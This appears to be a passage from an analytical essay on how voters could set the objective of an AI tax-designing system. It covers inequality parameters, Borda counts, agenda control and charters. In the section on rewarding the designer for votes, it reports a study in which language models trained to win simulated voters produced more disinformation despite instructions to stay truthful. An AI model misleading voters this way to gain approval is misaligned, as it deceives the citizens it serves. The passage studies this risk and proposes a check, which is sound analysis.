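The simplest design asks voters how much the designer should care about inequality. They could choose the parameter *p* from the first section, which runs from the plain average of everyone's wellbeing (*p* = 1) through the Nash function (*p* = 0) to maximin. Suppose the designer has found three schedules for three groups of equal size:

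| Setting | Poorest group's wellbeing | Middle group's wellbeing | Richest group's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 26 | 80 |
| Nash | 15 | 30 | 66 |
| Maximin | 18 | 24 | 68 |

Each schedule is the best of the three by its own formula. Nash beats average with the votes of the poorest and middle groups, maximin beats Nash with the votes of the poorest and richest, and average beats maximin with the votes of the middle and richest. A vote on a single number can therefore produce a cycle. If the richest group had only 58 under maximin, each step towards maximin would be better for poorer groups than for richer ones. Nash, the middle group's favourite, would then beat both of the others.

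When the choice behaves like this, the laboratory evidence is encouraging. In Los Angeles, groups in which each member named a tax rate ended up close to the middle earner's predicted favourite. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for agreeing on a numerical threshold for an AI system, because they limit the influence of extreme and strategic votes. But a tax rate is much easier to understand than *p*, and Bachmann and colleagues regard eliciting non-experts' preferences about technical choices as an unsolved problem.

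Two tests could detect problems before a binding vote. A poll on every pair of settings, showing the tax bills each would produce, would reveal any cycle in majority preferences. Asking the same people to choose a number and then, separately, a set of tax bills would show whether they understood the number. If many people's answers conflicted, the vote on the number would mean little.

The best argument for this design is that it limits what a majority can do to the poor. Every setting from average to maximin gives a worse-off person's wellbeing at least as much weight as a better-off person's. The middle group can still choose the setting that suits it best, but it can't have its wellbeing weighted above that of the poorest, a safeguard that a vote on whole schedules lacks.

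### A vote on the designer's proposals

Voters could instead choose among schedules that the designer proposes. Suppose its three best proposals are A, B and C from the cycle described earlier, and the ballot can include only two. Each pair has a different winner, so whoever chooses the pair decides the outcome. If the ballot offers one proposal against current law, the outcome also depends on current law, which is the reversion point.

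An AI would probably make this problem worse. People need time and negotiation to find a schedule that can defeat current law, but a program could search millions of alternatives and list the groups that would support each one. A government could use it to find a new majority every year. Candidates in the simulation by Karten and colleagues already reasoned this way. One proposed a platform that "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter".

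Researchers often choose the menu of options that voters see. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, a 2025 study, had language-model agents vote under three rules on 27 packages, which combined three levels each of a sales tax, a transit fare and a fee for drivers. A community that wanted a sales tax between two of the levels could not vote for it. Comparing voting rules on a fixed menu also doesn't show how the choice of menu affects the outcome.

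There is some evidence against cycles. Koster and colleagues found none in a tournament among many rules for dividing the fund. But their rules varied in only two ways, and their simulated players voted with probabilities that changed gradually with the payoffs. Such uncertainty can remove cycles, as in theories of party competition, so the result may not carry over to a referendum.

The design would be failing if polls showed that a majority preferred an excluded schedule to the winner, or if successive ballots kept reversing one another. Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing any AI system that takes account of people's preferences by comparing the outcome with what the system would have done without considering them. If a majority preferred the designer's original choice to the vote's winner, the vote would have made things worse by the majority's own standard.

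One remedy is to allow only monotonic reforms on the ballot, since these can't form a cycle by themselves. A program could easily check whether each proposal is monotonic, but the rule would have blocked Colorado's 2026 amendment, which voters approved. Letting citizens' groups add schedules to the ballot would restrict the menu writer without excluding reforms like Colorado's, but it would also allow cycles.

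### Rankings instead of majority votes

Another way to avoid cycles is to use people's full rankings. Under the Borda count, each voter gives a schedule one point for every schedule they like less and takes away one point for every schedule they like more. The schedule with the highest total wins, so there can be ties but no cycles.

Ivanov (2022), in *Borda-optimal taxation of labour income*, calculated which tax schedule would win a Borda vote in the United States. The schedules had up to four brackets, with marginal rates from −200 to 90 percent. Each had to fund $11,735 of government services per adult and could also make an equal payment to everyone. Ivanov simulated the vote by assuming that 14 representative earners ranked the schedules by what was best for themselves, and weighted each earner by the share of the population they represented.

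| Elasticity | Equal payment, Borda | Top marginal rate, Borda | Equal payment, utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $7,708 | 70% | $11,965 |
| 0.5 | $5,620 | 50% | $7,305 |
| 1 | $3,823 | 40% | $3,975 |

The winning schedules were progressive at the two lower elasticities. At an elasticity of 1, the average tax rate was nearly flat from about $33,000 to $926,000. The Borda count seems to favour low earners less than a utilitarian planner would, but Ivanov has little confidence in this comparison. With at most three brackets instead of four, the Borda payment was slightly larger than the utilitarian one at an elasticity of 0.5.

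The winner therefore still depends on which schedules are on the menu. Schedules A, B and C tie at zero under the Borda count. If someone adds an exact copy of B, A wins with a score of 1, because two groups prefer A to B and the Borda count now includes that preference twice. Adding a copy of C instead makes B win, and adding a copy of A makes C win. Ivanov removes exact duplicates, but someone still has to decide how finely to space the tax rates and income thresholds.

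Supporters of the Borda count argue that it reflects the strength of people's preferences better than a two-way vote, since a voter who ranks ten schedules between two others probably sees a larger difference between those two than a voter who ranks them next to each other. It also suits an AI system that predicts each person's preferences. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes several ways to build such a system, including pooling everyone's answers to train one model, or training a model of each person and having the models vote. People who fill in their own ballots could rank a strong rival to their favorite schedule last to hurt its score. Predicted ballots would prevent this, but people would have to trust the predictions.

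### Rewarding the designer for votes

A government could also train the designer to win votes, as Koster and colleagues did. Nobody would then have to write down a welfare function, because the weights would follow from how people vote. In their model, a simulated player's vote depended on payouts relative to starting coins, so for two equally undecided players, one extra coin for someone who started with 2 had the same effect on that player's vote as five extra coins for someone who started with 10. Some AI tax designers use the same inverse-income weighting, but here it came from a pattern in pilot votes rather than from anyone's view of what is fair.

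In a general election, theory predicts that the weights would also favour groups with many swing voters, whatever their needs. Analysts could detect this by estimating the weight the designer gives each group and checking whether it tracks the group's income or how easily its votes shift. They would need to repeat the check after each round of training, because voters' loyalties change.

Training for votes could also encourage deception if the designer writes the public explanation of its proposals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to write campaign statements that simulated voters preferred. The trained models beat the originals by a few percentage points in head-to-head contests. Disinformation appeared in 6 to 7 percent of their statements, up from 5 to 6 percent before training, an increase of about a quarter, despite instructions to stay truthful.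 A tax designer trained to win votes could exploit the same mistakes about who pays that appeared in the estate tax surveys. Having independent officials describe each schedule would reduce this risk.

Human politicians also court swing voters and mislead people, so a fair comparison is with existing elections. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They note that designers could add constraints to the voting objective to protect particular groups, though they don't consider any solution straightforward. Such constraints would help, but somebody would have to choose them, and that choice is part of setting the objective.

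### An objective in a charter

Finally, voters could write the objective into a charter. Like other constitutional tax rules, the charter would need an amendment procedure demanding enough that a simple majority could not cancel it, and it would have to last long enough for people to be unsure of their future incomes.

A vague charter would leave the choice of objective to the AI. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to set tax rates for 50 simulated households in whatever way it considered "best for society". The model's interpretation of that phrase determined the rates, and no one had voted for it. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because it avoids contentious welfare calculations. They scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity. Over 120 simulated months, the model's schedules scored higher than the US federal income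 tax and a schedule from optimal tax theory. Results were similar with two other models, although one did worse towards the end.

Even a precise charter leaves officials some discretion. Suppose it fixes the welfare weights so that *g*, the weighted average income divided by the ordinary average, is 0.8. The best flat tax is then 44 percent if officials put the elasticity at 0.25, and 29 percent if they put it at 0.5. A government that wanted lower taxes could keep the charter but appoint economists who favour the higher estimate. The US Senate did something similar in 2025 when it kept the Byrd rule but changed the baseline. A large change in tax rates without an amendment or a comparable change in the economy would be a warning sign.

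A charter could reduce this risk by specifying who estimates the elasticity, what data they use and how often they can revise the figure. It could also prohibit new taxes on past savings and name the AI model, since a replacement might respond differently to the same text. But future voters may regret each added detail and find it hard to reverse. An expiry date, like the one on Switzerland's federal income tax, would force a new vote, though it would also create a reversion point that an agenda setter could exploit.

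### Objectives, outcomes or neither

Bachmann and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say in its objective, because setting the objective means choosing between goals such as fairness and cost. A few developers usually make these choices now. Ivanov similarly complains that tax theory relies on welfare functions that seem disconnected from democracy.

Voting on the objective instead of the tax also has the practical advantage that the tax can adjust to new evidence. In the charter example, the rate falls from 44 to 29 percent when good evidence shows that people respond more strongly to taxes than expected. If voters had fixed the rate itself at 44 percent, it would stay there until they voted again.

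The main objection is that voters who understand an objective will judge it by the tax it produces. A middle earner who can work out which value of *p* gives them the lowest tax bill has a reason to choose that value, whatever they think about fairness. Someone who can't work it out has to guess from an abstract formula. A vote on objectives is most likely to differ from an ordinary tax vote when the objective will last for decades and people can't predict their own incomes.

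Voting on outcomes is easier for people. Players in Koster and colleagues' experiment didn't need to understand how the AI's rule worked, because they had played ten rounds under it. A country could try a tax schedule for a few years before a vote, as California did with its temporary top rates, but it can't try two schedules on everyone at once. Voters would also still depend on whoever chose the schedules.

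Others would leave both choices to elected representatives. Koster and colleagues say that they are not proposing "AI government" and that people should decide whether to adopt what the system designs. Legislators can bargain over details and protect minorities in ways that a single vote cannot, and they have more time than most citizens to study a tax. For some technical decisions, Bachmann and colleagues suggest a middle course in which a council of citizens deliberates with expert advice.

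Agenda control remains a problem even if representatives choose the objective. Koster and colleagues count it as a safeguard that people choose the rival rules an AI's proposal has to beat. This does check the AI, but it also gives those people influence over the result. The AI's rule won 66% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule but only 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one, so an official who wanted it adopted could choose the strict egalitarian rule as its opponent.
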